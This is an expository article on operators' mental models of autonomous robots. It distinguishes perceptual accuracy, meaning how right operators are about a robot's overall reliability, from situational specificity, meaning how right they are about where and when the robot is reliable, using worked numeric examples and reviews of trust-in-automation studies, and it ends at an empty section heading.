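# Situational specificity and perceptual accuracy as measures of operators' mental models of autonomous robots

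## What is an operator's mental model of a robot?

An operator's mental model of a robot is the set of beliefs about how the robot works that the operator uses to predict what it will do. These beliefs matter most when the robot acts by itself and the operator only supervises, because the operator has to judge when the robot will cope alone. Perceptual accuracy measures whether the operator is right about how reliable the robot is overall, and situational specificity measures whether the operator is right about where and when it is reliable.

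### Supervisory control

A hospital robot might carry medicines from the pharmacy to the wards while an operator in a control room watches its camera picture and its position on a floor plan, and monitors several other robots. If the robot stops in front of a lift, with people and trolleys around it, it may be waiting for a gap. In that case it will move on within half a minute, and interfering would waste time. It may also have lost track of its position, in which case it will stay there until someone drives it out with a joystick. The picture on the screen is the same either way, so the operator has to decide whether to take over based on little more than a belief about what such a stop usually means.

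Engineers call this arrangement supervisory control, meaning that a person monitors an autonomous system and intervenes when needed. Sheridan's *Automation* divides the supervisor's work into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing problems, intervening if necessary, and learning from experience. Someone in the hospital plans the robot's round and enters it before the robot moves. When the robot stops at the lift, the operator has to monitor it, diagnose the problem, and perhaps intervene. An operator who remembers the next week how the stop ended has learned from it. The chapter *The psychodynamics of human-machine interaction* compares the supervisor to a person who works through a talented assistant. The supervisor must estimate the system's state before deciding whether it needs help.

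### Describing, explaining and predicting

By 1985, engineers who study how people control machines had assumed for at least twenty years that operators carry models of those machines in their heads, and cognitive psychologists had recently taken up the idea. Rouse and Morris (1985) reviewed the literature in *On Looking into the Black Box* and found surprisingly few explicit definitions. They proposed that a mental model is whatever enables people to describe a system's purpose and form, explain how it functions and why it is in its present state, and predict its future states. The hospital operator can describe the robot as a cart that delivers medicines, explain that it stopped because its sensors register obstacles on all sides, and predict that it will move again when the people leave.

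Of these abilities, prediction bears most directly on the choice between waiting and taking over, and an operator can sometimes predict what a robot will do without being able to explain why. An operator who has watched forty stops at that lift may simply remember that nearly all of them ended without intervention. Rouse and Morris's definition covers knowledge that a person remembers as well as knowledge that a person works out. They acknowledged that it does not fully separate a mental model from knowledge in general, and they worried that research in the area might conclude only that people "have to know something in order to perform their tasks". Researchers can avoid this problem by specifying what the knowledge is about and which decision it serves. For a robot's supervisor, the knowledge is about the robot's behaviour and the decision is whether to step in.

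A mental model also differs from situation awareness, which is an operator's knowledge of the relevant elements in the environment at the time. *A Knowledge-based Treatment of Human-Automation Systems* (Moses and Shamo, 2013) gives the example of a driver who sees that her speedometer reads 40 miles per hour and that she has just passed a sign for 25. Her situation awareness includes both numbers, and her mental model includes the knowledge that driving above the limit may lead to a ticket. She has to combine the two to realize that she is at risk. In the hospital, an operator with an excellent model of the robot can still miss the stop because he is looking at another screen, while a colleague may notice it at once but misinterpret it. Better displays and alerts would help the operator who missed the stop, but the colleague needs to learn more about the robot.

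Moses and Shamo argue that an operator's mental model of any system of ordinary size must be incomplete, because the system can behave in more ways than anyone could learn. Operators can also draw only a few inferences in the time available, so even memorising all of the robot's code would not help the operator at the lift. Moses and Shamo instead ask that the operator's knowledge be sound and adequate. It is sound if the facts he relies on and the inferences he can draw are true, and adequate if he can always recognise behaviour that violates the system's specification.

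Adequacy in this sense is necessary for a supervisor, but the hospital operator needs a little more. A robot can meet its specification while heading for a lobby where it will get stuck, and the decision to take over depends on what will happen there. The operator needs correct predictions for the few decisions that actually come up. He can make them without knowing how the route-planning software works, and for a while even from a false explanation. Suppose he thinks that crowds stop the robot at the lift, when the real cause is reflections from the metal doors, which happen to be worst in the afternoon when visitors arrive. His predictions will be correct every afternoon until a bright Sunday with no visitors, when he will expect the robot to reach the lift without trouble and the reflections will stop it.

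People easily form false explanations of robots because they begin building a mental model from whatever they can see and hear, which may have nothing to do with what the robot can do. *Building Appropriate Trust in Human-Robot Teams* (Ososky, Schuster and colleagues, 2013) describes two examples. In a 2005 experiment, people assumed that a robot speaking Chinese knew more about Chinese landmarks than one speaking English. In a 2002 experiment, a robot's physical appearance affected how reliable people rated it.

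### Trust, reliance and calibration

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, a review that drew on research about trust between people, distinguish believing that a system works from trusting it and relying on it. They define trust as an attitude: the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and that person stands to lose something. Reliance is a behaviour, such as letting the system act or following its advice. Lee and See borrow from social psychology the idea that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. An operator's belief that a robot frees itself nine times in ten is part of the operator's mental model. Feeling comfortable about leaving the robot at the lift is trust, and turning to another screen is reliance.

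Operators' use of a system does not always reflect what they believe about it. An operator may trust an automatic system and intend to use it but have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. In a starker army example from Ososky and colleagues, a soldier might always send a robot to deal with a bomb because of the danger, however confident he is that he could disarm it himself. We would learn very little about that soldier's beliefs about the robot from the fact that he uses it.

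Calibration, in its general sense, is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. Lee and See call trust that exceeds the system's capabilities "overtrust" and trust that falls short of them "distrust". In *Humans and Automation* (1997), Parasuraman and Riley called the corresponding errors in behaviour "misuse", which is overreliance on automation, and "disuse", which is its neglect or underuse. Lee and See give an example of each. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In some paper mills, operators rejected the automated controllers and lost part of their benefit.

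Disuse can be the fault of the designer rather than the operator. Parasuraman and Riley attribute much of it to false alarms, which become more common when designers set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the fault is. For example, if a hypothetical robot develops a serious fault on one trip in a thousand, and its alarm catches every such fault but also sounds on 1 per cent of healthy trips, there will be about ten false alarms and one true one in a thousand trips. An operator who concludes that the alarm is usually false is right, but will sooner or later ignore a real fault.

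Ososky and colleagues argue that designers should aim for trust that fits the robot's abilities, rather than as much trust as possible. They say an operator can trust a robot appropriately only with a sufficiently developed mental model of what it can and cannot do. They cite a 2005 survey in which unmanned ground vehicles ran for only 6 to 20 hours between failures, and argue that such machines are still useful if people can understand or predict their behavior. This seems right, since an operator can plan around a robot that always fails at the same doorway more easily than around one that fails half as often but in unpredictable places. However, the paper is conceptual and reports no experiment testing whether operators with better mental models have better-calibrated trust.

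### Two studies of people at work

Much of the research on trust in automation took place in laboratories, where students learned to run simulated plants in an hour or two. Two field studies examined the problem among people doing real jobs.

*Autonomy and Common Ground in Human-Robot Interaction* (Stubbs, Hinds and Wettergreen, 2007) reports a two-year observational study of how scientists worked with a remote rover in Chile's Atacama Desert. Its central idea is common ground, which here means an accurate, shared understanding of the robot's context, planning and actions. The users were far from the rover and could misjudge any of these.

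The rover worked at different levels of autonomy, and Stubbs and colleagues found that the obstacles to common ground changed with the level. Misunderstandings persisted with greater autonomy, and a highly autonomous robot created its own difficulties for people trying to maintain a shared mental model. This may be because operators know the plan when they command each movement, but have to reconstruct the robot's reasons when it makes its own decisions. By watching the collaboration unfold, the researchers could catch misunderstandings that nobody would have thought to ask about in a questionnaire, but this kind of observation does not produce a score for the accuracy of each user's model.

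Balfe, Sharples and Wilson (2018), in *Understanding Is Key*, studied railway signallers in the United Kingdom. The automation they worked with had no physical body, but signallers are in much the same position as the operator in the hospital. Automatic Route Setting (ARS) uses the timetable to set routes for trains and decides which train goes first when some are late. Signalling centres have had it since the late 1980s, according to the thesis *Appropriate automation of rail signalling systems*. ARS does not indicate which route it will set next, so the signaller has to anticipate this from experience. The signaller can set a route before ARS does, switch ARS off over one section of track, or disable it altogether.

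The researchers sat with 21 signallers, each with at least five years' experience of the system, at eight workstations in four signalling centres. They made 24 observations of 90 minutes each, all in the late afternoon, and noted every five seconds whether the signaller was monitoring, intervening, planning, communicating or doing something unrelated to signalling. Afterwards each signaller rated his agreement with 19 statements, such as "I understand how ARS works". On average the signallers spent 48 per cent of the time monitoring and 9 per cent intervening, but individual signallers spent anywhere from 1 to 19 per cent of the time intervening. Signallers at the same workstation behaved quite differently even when the traffic was nearly identical.

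On the questionnaire, signallers who intervened little differed from those who intervened a lot mainly in reported understanding. They agreed more strongly that they understood how ARS works and why it makes its decisions. They also reported more trust in it, but the two groups' ratings of its competence did not differ significantly. Taken together, the signallers were surer of what ARS does than of why, and the statement about understanding why it decides as it does scored lowest of the statements about understanding.

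Balfe and colleagues conclude that understanding may matter more than reliability or competence in real, safety-critical work. The evidence for this is thin, since the comparison by intervention was between groups of eight and five signallers. With 19 statements and three ways of grouping the signallers (by monitoring, by intervention and by time spent off the task), there were up to 57 comparisons. About three would look significant by chance, and nine did. The direction of cause is also unclear, because signallers who seldom interfere with ARS may see more of how it behaves on its own.

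A deeper problem is that the signallers rated their own understanding, and the researchers did not test it by asking them to predict which route ARS would set. Rouse and Morris had already described operators of an industrial process who did not do what they said they would, and Sheridan judged the art of inferring people's mental models "still very primitive". The researchers also did not assess whether each intervention was needed. They counted interventions as disuse of the automation, but a signaller who steps in just before ARS holds up the wrong train has used it well.

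The signallers all agreed that ARS performs well in normal running, and they strongly disagreed that it performs well when services are disrupted. Balfe and colleagues suggest that signallers may build up a set of situations in which they trust the system, and take control themselves in the others. Overall trust in ARS was neutral, but that rating could come from a signaller who knows exactly when to let the system run or from one who is lukewarm about it in every situation.

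## How does knowing how reliable a robot is differ from knowing where and when it is reliable?

The signallers' neutral rating of Automatic Route Setting could reflect very different beliefs about when it works, and so could a correct estimate of a robot's overall reliability. Suppose the hospital's delivery robot makes as many trips by day as at night, and finishes 82 per cent of its day trips and 98 per cent of its night trips unaided. Its overall reliability is then 90 per cent. An operator who estimates 90 per cent for both day and night is right about the overall figure, but he overestimates the robot's reliability by 8 points during the day and underestimates it by 8 points at night.

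Perceptual accuracy is how close the operator's estimate of the robot's reliability (perceived reliability) is to its actual reliability at a given time. Situational specificity is how closely the differences in the operator's estimates between situations match the differences in the robot's actual reliability. A situation is a set of conditions, such as a place, task, mode or time of day, in which the robot's reliability stays roughly constant. The operator who always says 90 per cent has perfect perceptual accuracy and no situational specificity.

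### Where the two terms come from

The term "perceptual accuracy" comes from *Are Well-calibrated Users Effective Users?* (Merritt, Lee and colleagues, 2015), a study of how the calibration of trust relates to performance on a task that people did with automated help. Of its two companion measures, perceptual sensitivity is how much perceived reliability changes when actual reliability changes, and trust sensitivity is how much trust changes. An operator who always estimates reliability ten percentage points too low has poor perceptual accuracy but high perceptual sensitivity. Another operator might believe all year that a robot is 90 per cent reliable, while a worn wheel lowers its reliability to 80 per cent and a repair restores it to 90. His estimate would be exactly right at the end of the year, even though he had noticed neither change.

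The term "specificity" comes from Lee and See, who use it with calibration and resolution to describe how trust can fail to match what a system can do.

Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes levels of capability. Lee and See credit the idea to work by Cohen, Parasuraman and Freeman from the late 1990s. When resolution is poor, large differences in capability correspond to small differences in trust, so an operator trusts a robot that succeeds half the time about as much as one that almost always succeeds.

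Specificity concerns what a person's trust is attached to. Someone with high functional specificity trusts each function or mode of a system according to what it can do, while someone with low functional specificity has one level of trust for the whole system. Temporal specificity is high when trust follows moment-to-moment changes in capability, and low when it reflects only long-term changes. Under temporal specificity, Lee and See also count changes of context that affect what the system can do. In the hospital, an operator would need functional specificity to trust the robot in corridors but not with the lift, and temporal specificity to trust it less as the lobby fills with visitors.

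Situational specificity combines functional and temporal specificity and applies them to the operator's estimates of reliability instead of the operator's trust. Estimates are more practical because researchers can compare them with the robot's actual success rate. If an operator estimates 80 per cent and the actual rate is 70 per cent, the error is 10 points. A trust rating of five out of seven has no actual value for comparison, so a researcher can tell whether trust rises and falls with reliability but not whether the level of trust is correct.

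Resolution and specificity are easy to confuse, but an operator can have one without the other. An operator who knows that a robot does worse in the lobby than in the corridors, but thinks the gap is 2 points when it is 30, has beliefs that are specific to the place but poor in resolution. Another operator's beliefs have good resolution but lack specificity if he ranks all five robots in the fleet correctly and estimates the gaps between them well, yet assumes that each robot performs equally well everywhere in the building.

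Situational specificity is different from "situational trust", despite the similar names. Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues (2023), in *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, describe a classification by Hoff and Bashir that separates a person's general disposition to trust machines, trust learned from experience with a particular system, and situational trust. Situational trust varies with outside conditions such as the weather, but also with the operator's workload and mood, so it can change for reasons unrelated to the system's performance. If an operator trusts the robot less at the end of a long shift, his trust depends on the situation, but it shows situational specificity only if the robot also performs worse then.

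People's general readiness to trust may even make their trust more specific. Lee and See discuss a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that included a condition where the automation's reliability stayed constant. Contrary to expectation, people in that condition who scored high on a scale of complacency towards automation detected 53.4 per cent of its failures, while those who scored low detected 18.7 per cent. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what the automation can do in each situation, though they offer this only as a possibility to investigate. Detecting failures is also a different task from predicting where they will occur.

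Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, note that other researchers mostly cite Lee and See for calibration, resolution and specificity, rather than for their larger model of how trust develops. They also review a distinction from philosophy that applies to both measures. Trust is well-grounded if it matches what the trusted party can do, and justified if it rests on good evidence. Someone may therefore have well-grounded trust only by chance, or justified trust that is too high because it rests on forged performance reports they had no reason to doubt.

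An operator can estimate a robot's overall reliability correctly by chance. If the robot is 90 per cent reliable, a new operator who guesses 90 per cent before seeing it move gets the same score for perceptual accuracy as a colleague who gives that estimate after a year of experience. Guessing correctly is much harder for a dozen situations in which the robot's reliability varies widely, so a good score for situational specificity is better evidence that the operator has learned something about the robot.

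### Local and global calibration in robotics

Sanneman and Shah (2020), in *Trust Considerations for Explainable Robots*, applied Lee and See's functional specificity to robotics, calling it "local trust". Their example is a partly autonomous vehicle trained on a lot of highway data and little city data. It may drive adequately without help on highways but worse on city streets, so its user needs to understand this difference. Sanneman and Shah call for robots to explain themselves in ways that help users calibrate this local trust.

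They also want users to have global information, such as the average number of miles between failures. No user will meet every driving situation while learning how the vehicle behaves, and the overall figure gives users a starting point for judging a new one. But the figure is a good first guess only when the new situation resembles the ones that produced it. If the vehicle covered most of its miles on highways, its average distance between failures would make a driver too confident on a first trip into a city.

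Sanneman and Shah give examples of what a factory robot might tell a worker, some of which would help with perceptual accuracy and others with specificity. If the robot reported that it places 90 per cent of items correctly, a worker who believed this would have an accurate overall estimate but would not know which items it misplaces. The robot could also explain that it can lift parts of up to 10 kilograms, or that it cannot sense a person in its workspace. The worker would then know which parts to move himself and when to stand clear, but not how often the robot succeeds.

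The paper is short and conceptual, and it tests none of this on users. It recommends measuring trust with both a questionnaire and a measure of behaviour, such as how often people rely on the robot. Such questionnaires ask whether users trust a system's outputs and would follow its advice. A driver who trusts the vehicle only on highways would have trouble answering, so researchers measuring local trust would have to ask the questions separately for each context.

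Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*, apply all three of Lee and See's terms to robots. For example, a user shows poor resolution by trusting a robot equally whether it grasps objects successfully 60 or 90 per cent of the time. A user shows poor specificity by seeing that a robot grasps reliably and assuming that it will also hand objects over safely. They say designers have to make such differences visible, because users cannot distinguish levels of capability that look the same from outside.

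One proposal for evaluating a robot is to ask users to estimate quantities such as its task success rate, its sensing range and the contact force it tolerates, and then subtract the validated values from their estimates. The sign of the difference shows whether a user overestimates or underestimates the robot. For the success rate, this measures perceptual accuracy. It measures situational specificity only if researchers repeat it for several tasks or conditions and compare the errors, and the proposal doesn't specify whether they should.

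Pagliarani and colleagues ask researchers to report overestimates and underestimates separately, because the consequences differ. A person who overestimates a robot may come into unexpected contact with it. A person who underestimates it avoids using it, so he never discovers what it can do and his low estimate persists. They are also concerned that a robot may improve through learning while its user still believes what he saw in the first session, or that its hardware may wear out while months of uneventful use make him more confident. Single-session studies cannot detect either problem. The paper sets out a research agenda and has no data yet on how large these errors are in practice.

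### Trust as a function of operating conditions

Itoh and Tanaka had already expressed mathematically how one overall judgement relates to many local ones. In their model, as Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues present it, X is the set of all conditions in which a machine might operate, arranged from easy to difficult, and t(x) is the operator's trust in the machine under condition x. Trust equals 1 where the operator considers the machine dependable and 0 where he does not. Where he finds the machine unpredictable, trust is between 0 and 1, depending on his personality and experience. The review's formula, read literally, allows some conditions to fall into two of these cases at once, so the intermediate value makes most sense where the operator has no firm expectation either way.

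The operator's overall trust rating is then the average of t(x) over all the conditions in X. Suppose there are ten conditions, and one operator trusts the robot completely in the five easiest and not at all in the five hardest. His average is 0.5. A second operator, who is unsure about all ten and gives each 0.5, has the same average. Both would choose the same number on a ten-point trust scale. But the first would leave the robot alone in easy conditions, such as corridors, and take over in hard ones, such as at the lift, while nobody could predict what the second would do.

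Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues object that the model leaves out risk and relies on faith and personality without describing how to measure them. The model also gives every condition equal weight. If the hospital robot encounters nine of the ten conditions once a month and spends the rest of its time in empty corridors, an average over conditions will be a poor guide to how much of its work the operator trusts it to do.

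Arranging conditions by difficulty raises another problem, since what is difficult for a robot may look easy to a person. The reflecting lift doors that confuse the robot would not trouble a porter with a trolley. If an operator ranks conditions by how hard he would find them, his trust will vary a great deal between conditions but will not match the robot's reliability. The model as the review presents it cannot be used to detect this, because it describes the operator's trust but has no separate figure for the robot's actual performance in each condition, and judging whether an operator is right requires both.

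### Splitting the operator's error in two

Let r(s) be the robot's reliability in situation s and m(s) the operator's estimate of it. The operator's error in that situation is e(s) = m(s) − r(s), which is positive if he overestimates the robot and negative if he underestimates it. Each situation counts in proportion to its share of the work. Averaging the errors themselves would let overestimates and underestimates cancel, so statisticians usually square them first. The average of the squares is the mean squared error, and it always splits into two parts:

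mean of e² = (mean of e)² + variance of e

Each error is the sum of the average error and a remainder specific to that situation. Squaring this sum gives the square of the average error, the square of the remainder, and twice the product of the two. The remainders average to zero by definition, so the product term disappears when we average over situations. The average squared error is therefore the square of the average error plus the average squared remainder, which is the variance of the errors.

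The squared average error measures failure of perceptual accuracy, and is zero when the operator's estimates, averaged over the work, equal the robot's overall reliability. The variance of the errors measures failure of situational specificity. It is zero when the operator is wrong by the same amount and in the same direction everywhere, because the differences between his estimates then match the real differences in reliability. The hospital operator who always says 90 per cent has errors of +0.08 by day and −0.08 at night, so his average error is zero and his mean squared error of 0.0064 is all variance.

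The variance splits further, in a way that separates resolution from the rest of specificity. Let σ_m be the standard deviation of the operator's estimates across situations, which measures how widely they are spread, let σ_r be the standard deviation of the robot's actual reliability, and let ρ be the correlation between the two. Then

variance of e = (σ_m − σ_r)² + 2σ_m σ_r (1 − ρ)

The squared difference between the standard deviations is large when the operator's estimates are too bunched together or too spread out. Lee and See call bunching poor resolution. The correlation term is large when he misjudges which situations give the robot trouble, for instance when he expects trouble in the corridors and none at the lift.

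If an operator gives the same reliability estimate for every situation, σ_m is zero and the variance of the operator's errors equals σ_r², the variance of the robot's reliability across situations. Ignoring differences between situations therefore adds more squared error when the robot's reliability varies more. Robots rarely perform equally well everywhere, but when one does, a single number fully describes its reliability and situational specificity has no value.

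An operator who knows how reliable a robot is in each situation, and how much of the work falls in each, can work out its overall reliability. He cannot work out its reliability in each situation from the overall figure, because countless combinations of local figures produce the same average. Researchers who want to know both an operator's overall judgement and his judgements about particular situations should ask for both, because people do not necessarily form overall judgements by averaging. Lee and See report that research on trust between people found no reliable relationship between trust in general and trust in specific others. If the same holds for robots, an operator's answer to "How reliable is it overall?" may differ from the average of his answers about particular places.

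### A robot on paved ground and in vegetation

An example with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of error affect an operator's decisions. Of a robot's tasks, 80 per cent are on paved ground, where it succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and 20 per cent are in vegetation, where it succeeds 40 per cent of the time. Its overall reliability is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.80, or 80 per cent. The operator can do any task by remote control and succeeds 70 per cent of the time on either kind of ground. He lets the robot act wherever he thinks its reliability is above 70 per cent, and takes over everywhere else.

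Operator A believes the robot is 80 per cent reliable on both kinds of ground. He is exactly right about its overall reliability. Since 80 is more than 70, he never takes over, and 80 per cent of the work succeeds.

Operator B believes the robot is 80 per cent reliable on paved ground and 30 per cent reliable in vegetation. Both estimates are 10 points too low, so his overall estimate is too low by the same amount. He lets the robot act on paved ground and takes over in vegetation, so 86 per cent of the work succeeds (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.7), which is the most that any operator with his skills could achieve with this robot.

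Operator C estimates the robot's reliability at 65 per cent on paved ground and 15 per cent in vegetation. He knows as well as B how much worse the robot is in vegetation, but both his estimates are 25 points too low. Because both are below 70 per cent, he never relies on the robot, and only 70 per cent of the work succeeds.

Two more operators help separate the effects. Operator D has the pattern backwards, estimating the robot's reliability at 65 per cent on paved ground and 90 per cent in vegetation. Operator E exaggerates the real difference, with estimates of 95 and 20 per cent.

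| Operator | Estimate, paved | Estimate, vegetation | Average estimate | Squared average error | Variance of errors | Mean squared error | Work that succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 80% |
| B | 80% | 30% | 70% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.01 | 86% |
| C | 65% | 15% | 55% | 0.0625 | 0 | 0.0625 | 70% |
| D | 65% | 90% | 70% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 64% |
| E | 95% | 20% | 80% | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 86% |

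A researcher who measured only perceptual accuracy would rank A above B, although B gets more work done. The researcher would also find no difference between B and D, whose estimates both average 70 per cent. D takes over where the robot does well and leaves it alone where it does badly, so he gets less done than he would by doing everything himself.

Specificity alone would not be a safe guide either, since B and C have the same specificity but make different decisions. An operator who is wrong by the same amount everywhere still decides correctly as long as his estimate is above the 70 per cent threshold for paved ground and below it for vegetation. The robot's true figure on paved ground is 90, so he can underestimate it by less than 20 points without harm. B's estimates are 10 points too low, which makes no difference, but C's are 25 points too low, which puts paved ground at 65 and loses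 him all the benefit of having a robot. A uniform overestimate could do no damage in this example, because one large enough to raise the estimate for vegetation to 70 would raise the estimate for paved ground to an impossible 120 per cent.

Specificity can therefore matter more than overall accuracy, but only until the overall error moves an estimate across the threshold at which the operator changes his decision. That threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose a failure by the robot is twice as bad as a failure by the operator, perhaps because someone has to walk out and free it. The operator fails at 30 per cent of tasks, so the robot is worth using only where it fails at less than 15 per cent, and the threshold rises to 85 per cent reliability. Paved ground still qualifies, at 90 per cent. B now takes over there by mistake, because he believes the robot is only 80 per cent reliable. E still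 makes the right decision in both places. B and E have the same mean squared error, and telling which of them is the better supervisor requires knowing how bad each kind of failure is.

The example simplifies the operator's job by assuming that he knows his own success rate, recognises the ground ahead in time, takes over without delay or effort, and always acts on his estimates. Lee and See's distinction between belief and reliance explains why a real operator might not act on them. An operator with B's beliefs who is too busy with other robots to take over in vegetation will get A's results.

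*Beyond Accuracy* (2025) makes a similar distinction for AI systems that report how confident they are in each answer. It separates a system's accuracy from its metacognitive sensitivity, which is how well its confidence distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. The paper uses signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell signals from noise, to derive a formula for how accurate a person will be with the system's help. The formula predicts that, under some conditions, people make better decisions with a less accurate system if its confidence is a better guide to when it is wrong. An experiment in which people made perceptual judgements with an AI's help supported this prediction. The confidence here belongs to the machine, while the beliefs in the paved-ground example belong to the operator, but in both cases people can make use of less accurate help if they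 can tell when it is right.

The way an operator counts the robot's successes and failures could be enough to make him resemble A or B. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues describe a model by Guo and Yang in which a person's trust depends on two running totals. One grows by a fixed amount after each success and the other by a fixed amount after each failure, and predicted trust is the success total divided by the sum of both. The model assumes that the machine's ability never changes, so it needs only one pair of totals. If we treat the result as an estimate of reliability, an operator who watches the robot for a long time and gives successes and failures equal weight will settle at 80 per cent for everything, like operator A.

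Guo and Yang also assume that failures affect trust more than successes do. If each failure counts double, the single estimate settles at 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 2 × 0.2), or about 67 per cent. This is below 70, so the operator stops using the robot altogether. If he still counts failures double but keeps separate totals for the two kinds of ground, his estimates settle at about 82 per cent on paved ground and 25 per cent in vegetation. These are close to B's estimates, and they lead to the best possible result. He is still pessimistic, but the robot's failures in vegetation no longer lower his estimate for paved ground.

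Separate estimates for each kind of ground also stay accurate when the workplace changes. Suppose the robot and its operator move to a site where half the work is in vegetation. The robot performs as well as before on each kind of ground, but its overall reliability falls from 80 to 65 per cent. B's estimates for the two kinds of ground are as accurate as before, and he achieves 80 per cent by taking over in vegetation. A still believes the robot is 80 per cent reliable everywhere. His estimate matched the robot's overall reliability at the old site but is now 15 points too high. Because he relies on the robot for everything, he achieves 65 per cent, which is less than he would manage alone.

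## How is perceptual accuracy measured, and does it predict performance?

Researchers measure perceptual accuracy by having people work with a system whose reliability the researchers control, asking them what percentage of the time it was right, and subtracting the true percentage from their answer. Most of these experiments use a decision aid instead of a robot. For each picture, the aid recommends an answer to a question, such as whether a suitcase contains a weapon, and the participant decides whether to accept it. Because the researchers write the recommendations in advance, they can make an aid exactly 90 per cent reliable by making 20 of its 200 recommendations wrong.

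The method works only if the true percentage is known. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, a study of how people rely on AI advice, had no measurements of a system's performance and instead asked users whether their trust matched what the system could do. An operator who thinks a robot is 95 per cent reliable when the true figure is 70 per cent will probably say that his trust matches, because he does not know he is wrong.

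### Signed and absolute differences

If a robot succeeds 90 per cent of the time, and five operators estimate its success rate at 80 per cent while five others estimate 100, their signed differences from the actual rate average zero, but their absolute differences average 10 percentage points. We can use the signed average to see whether the group tends to overestimate or underestimate the robot, and the absolute average to see how far off a typical operator is.

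The choice between signed and absolute differences also affects tests of whether accurate people perform better. If errors in both directions do harm, performance is best at a difference of zero and gets worse on either side. An ordinary correlation measures only linear relationships, so the correlation between signed differences and performance could be zero even if accuracy mattered a great deal. Absolute differences avoid this problem, but they do not separate the overestimates that lead to misuse from the underestimates that lead to disuse. Researchers who want to predict missed failures therefore need to keep the signs.

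### An X-ray screening experiment

Merritt and colleagues tested their three measures (perceptual accuracy, perceptual sensitivity and trust sensitivity) on people who screened X-ray images with automated help. A set of 150 luggage images from Merritt's university, published as *Assessment of vigilance performance and/or Reliance on Automated Decision Aids*, illustrates this kind of task. People judge whether each bag contains a dangerous item, and the answers of 990 adults established how difficult each image is.

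According to *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability* (Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues, 2024), the aid in Merritt's experiment was right 80, 85, 90 or 95 per cent of the time, depending on the block of images. Its reliability rose from block to block in one condition and fell in the other. A single block is enough to measure perceptual accuracy, but the sensitivity measures need at least two blocks with different reliability.

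In the rising condition, for example, a participant who said 88 per cent in every block would have an average absolute error of only 5 points but a perceptual sensitivity of zero. Another who said 70, 75, 80 and 85 per cent would be 10 points too low every time, but her estimates would rise exactly as much as the aid's reliability.

Rittenberg and colleagues report that calibration was "minimally associated" with how well people did the task and how well they detected the aid's failures. They suggest that good calibration may therefore bring less benefit than researchers had supposed.

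Trust has predicted performance somewhat better in another task. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (2024), people decided whether two photographs showed the same face, with advice from a simulated recognition system that was right 95 per cent of the time. The researchers subtracted each person's confidence in their own ability from their trust in the system. This difference had a rank correlation of 0.32 with how much people improved when using the system, so people's ranking on it accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in their ranking on improvement. Because the system was so accurate, higher trust was probably better calibrated. With a poor system, the correlation might be zero or negative.

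Performance can also hold steady while trust changes. Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, studied 36 active-duty military personnel who searched sonar images of the sea floor for threats. They did the task four times during more than 24 hours without sleep, once unaided and three times with a system that highlighted possible targets. The system behaved the same way each time. The participants' accuracy with it stayed stable but their trust in it fell, so trust alone would have wrongly predicted a loss of accuracy. Their confidence also became a poorer guide to whether they were right. Fatigue may not be the only reason for these changes, since the participants had also seen more of the system's false alarms by the later sessions.

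### Why a better estimate may not help

As in the paved-ground example, a better estimate of an aid's reliability helps only if it changes what someone does. A screener who is right about 70 per cent of images when working alone should generally follow an aid that is right 80 to 95 per cent of the time, whether he believes it is 75 or 95 per cent reliable. Rittenberg and colleagues cite evidence that an aid stops being useful when its reliability falls below about 70 per cent, and the aid in Merritt's experiment stayed well above that level. Accurate estimates would be more likely to affect performance in an experiment where the aid started out better than the participants and became worse than them.

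Detecting failures requires knowing which cases an aid is likely to get wrong. A screener who knows only that an aid is 90 per cent reliable can expect about 20 errors in 200 images, but can't tell which images they will be in. Suppose a quarter of the bags are cluttered, and the aid is right about 66 per cent of those and 98 per cent of the tidy ones. It is still 90 per cent reliable overall, but 17 of its 20 errors are among the 50 cluttered bags. A screener who knows this can catch most of the errors by rechecking those 50 images. If his beliefs lack this situational specificity, even a perfect estimate of overall reliability gives him no reason to recheck one bag rather than another. This could explain why calibration predicted so little about failure detection, although the measures were not designed to test that explanation.

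People also make poor use of good advice. In the face-matching experiment, even the participants who trusted the system were less accurate than the system alone. A person who is right 75 per cent of the time unaided, and who ignores a 95 per cent reliable system on a randomly chosen fifth of the face pairs, will be right 91 per cent of the time (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 75). That is 4 points below the system's accuracy, even if the person knows exactly how reliable the system is.

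*Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* found similar inefficiency among people who looked for knives in X-ray images with a 93 per cent reliable aid. It compared their results with statistical models of how two sources of information can be combined, and confirmed earlier findings that people fall short of the ideal. McCarley (2020), in *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*, reported that people working with an aid came close to the least efficient models and were much less efficient than pairs of people working together. That aid had a sensitivity, or d′, of 3. In signal detection theory, d′ measures how well a person or aid separates targets from everything else, and a value of 3 corresponds to about 93 per cent correct answers if there is no bias towards yes or no. The aid also displayed its level of certainty each time,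 which gave people some help in deciding when to believe it.

Self-confidence may weaken the link further, because people decide whether to accept advice partly by comparing the aid with themselves. Rittenberg and colleagues cite conflicting research on whether self-confidence changes with beliefs about the aid. Wiegmann, Rich and Zhang found in 2001 that people's self-confidence fell with a less reliable aid and rose with a more reliable one, but Moray and colleagues found no such relationship in a study with a simulated heat exchanger. If trust in the aid and self-confidence fall by the same amount, someone could correctly notice that the aid has got worse and still use it as before.

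### Noticing that reliability has changed

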